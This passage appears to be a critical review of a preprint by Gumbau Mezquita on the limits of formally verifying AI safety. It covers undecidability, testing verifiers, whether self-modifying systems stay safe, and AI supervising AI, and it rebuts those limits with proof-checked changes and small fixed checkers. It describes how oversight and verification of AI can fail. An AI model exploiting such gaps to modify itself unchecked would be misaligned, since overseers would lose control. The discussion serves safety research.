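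Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide the safety of any one fixed, finite system. COOL-MC does this with a frozen network in a finite MDP. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems at once. Even a single finite system may be too large to search, and Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. This is the state explosion problem, and it depends on the system, since he notes that his worst-case result doesn't make every specification intractable.

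Another of his theorems concerns verifiers that check an agent's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. For any such verifier, he constructs a system that behaves correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all others. This is right about testing, but he extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. The extension fails for verifiers that read the system's code or weights, because they can prove a property for infinitely many inputs without checking each one. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that doubles whole numbers always returns an even number. Interval bounds likewise cover infinitely many inputs to a network.

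In the part on self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita considers whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every system whether a change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. His further conclusion, that nobody can predict the outcome even for a system already known to be safe, doesn't follow from this proof. Suppose that every modification replaces the system with a program that never produces any output, which his conditions count as a failure. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions, yet we can predict that a safe system will fail after its next change. Other modification rules do make prediction impossible, for example if the next version runs an arbitrary program before it answers. Whether the outcome for a safe system can be predicted therefore depends on which changes the system may make,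 and engineers can restrict those.

The preprint lists several such restrictions. A developer can allow only a small, fixed set of changes, or require the system to attach a proof to each change and wait while a simple checker verifies it. The second approach delays changes and will reject some safe ones because their proofs are too complex. A developer who keeps the old network in service until its replacement has passed every check already does something similar.

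The proof-checking option also weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument against using AI to supervise AI. He reasons that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a proof checker doesn't have to be general. It can be a short, fixed program that verifies proofs it could never have found, and people can examine it once. It can't supply a proof where none exists or determine whether the property is the right one. Gumbau Mezquita himself writes that it is an empirical question whether a particular deployed system ever fails in the way his theorems allow.
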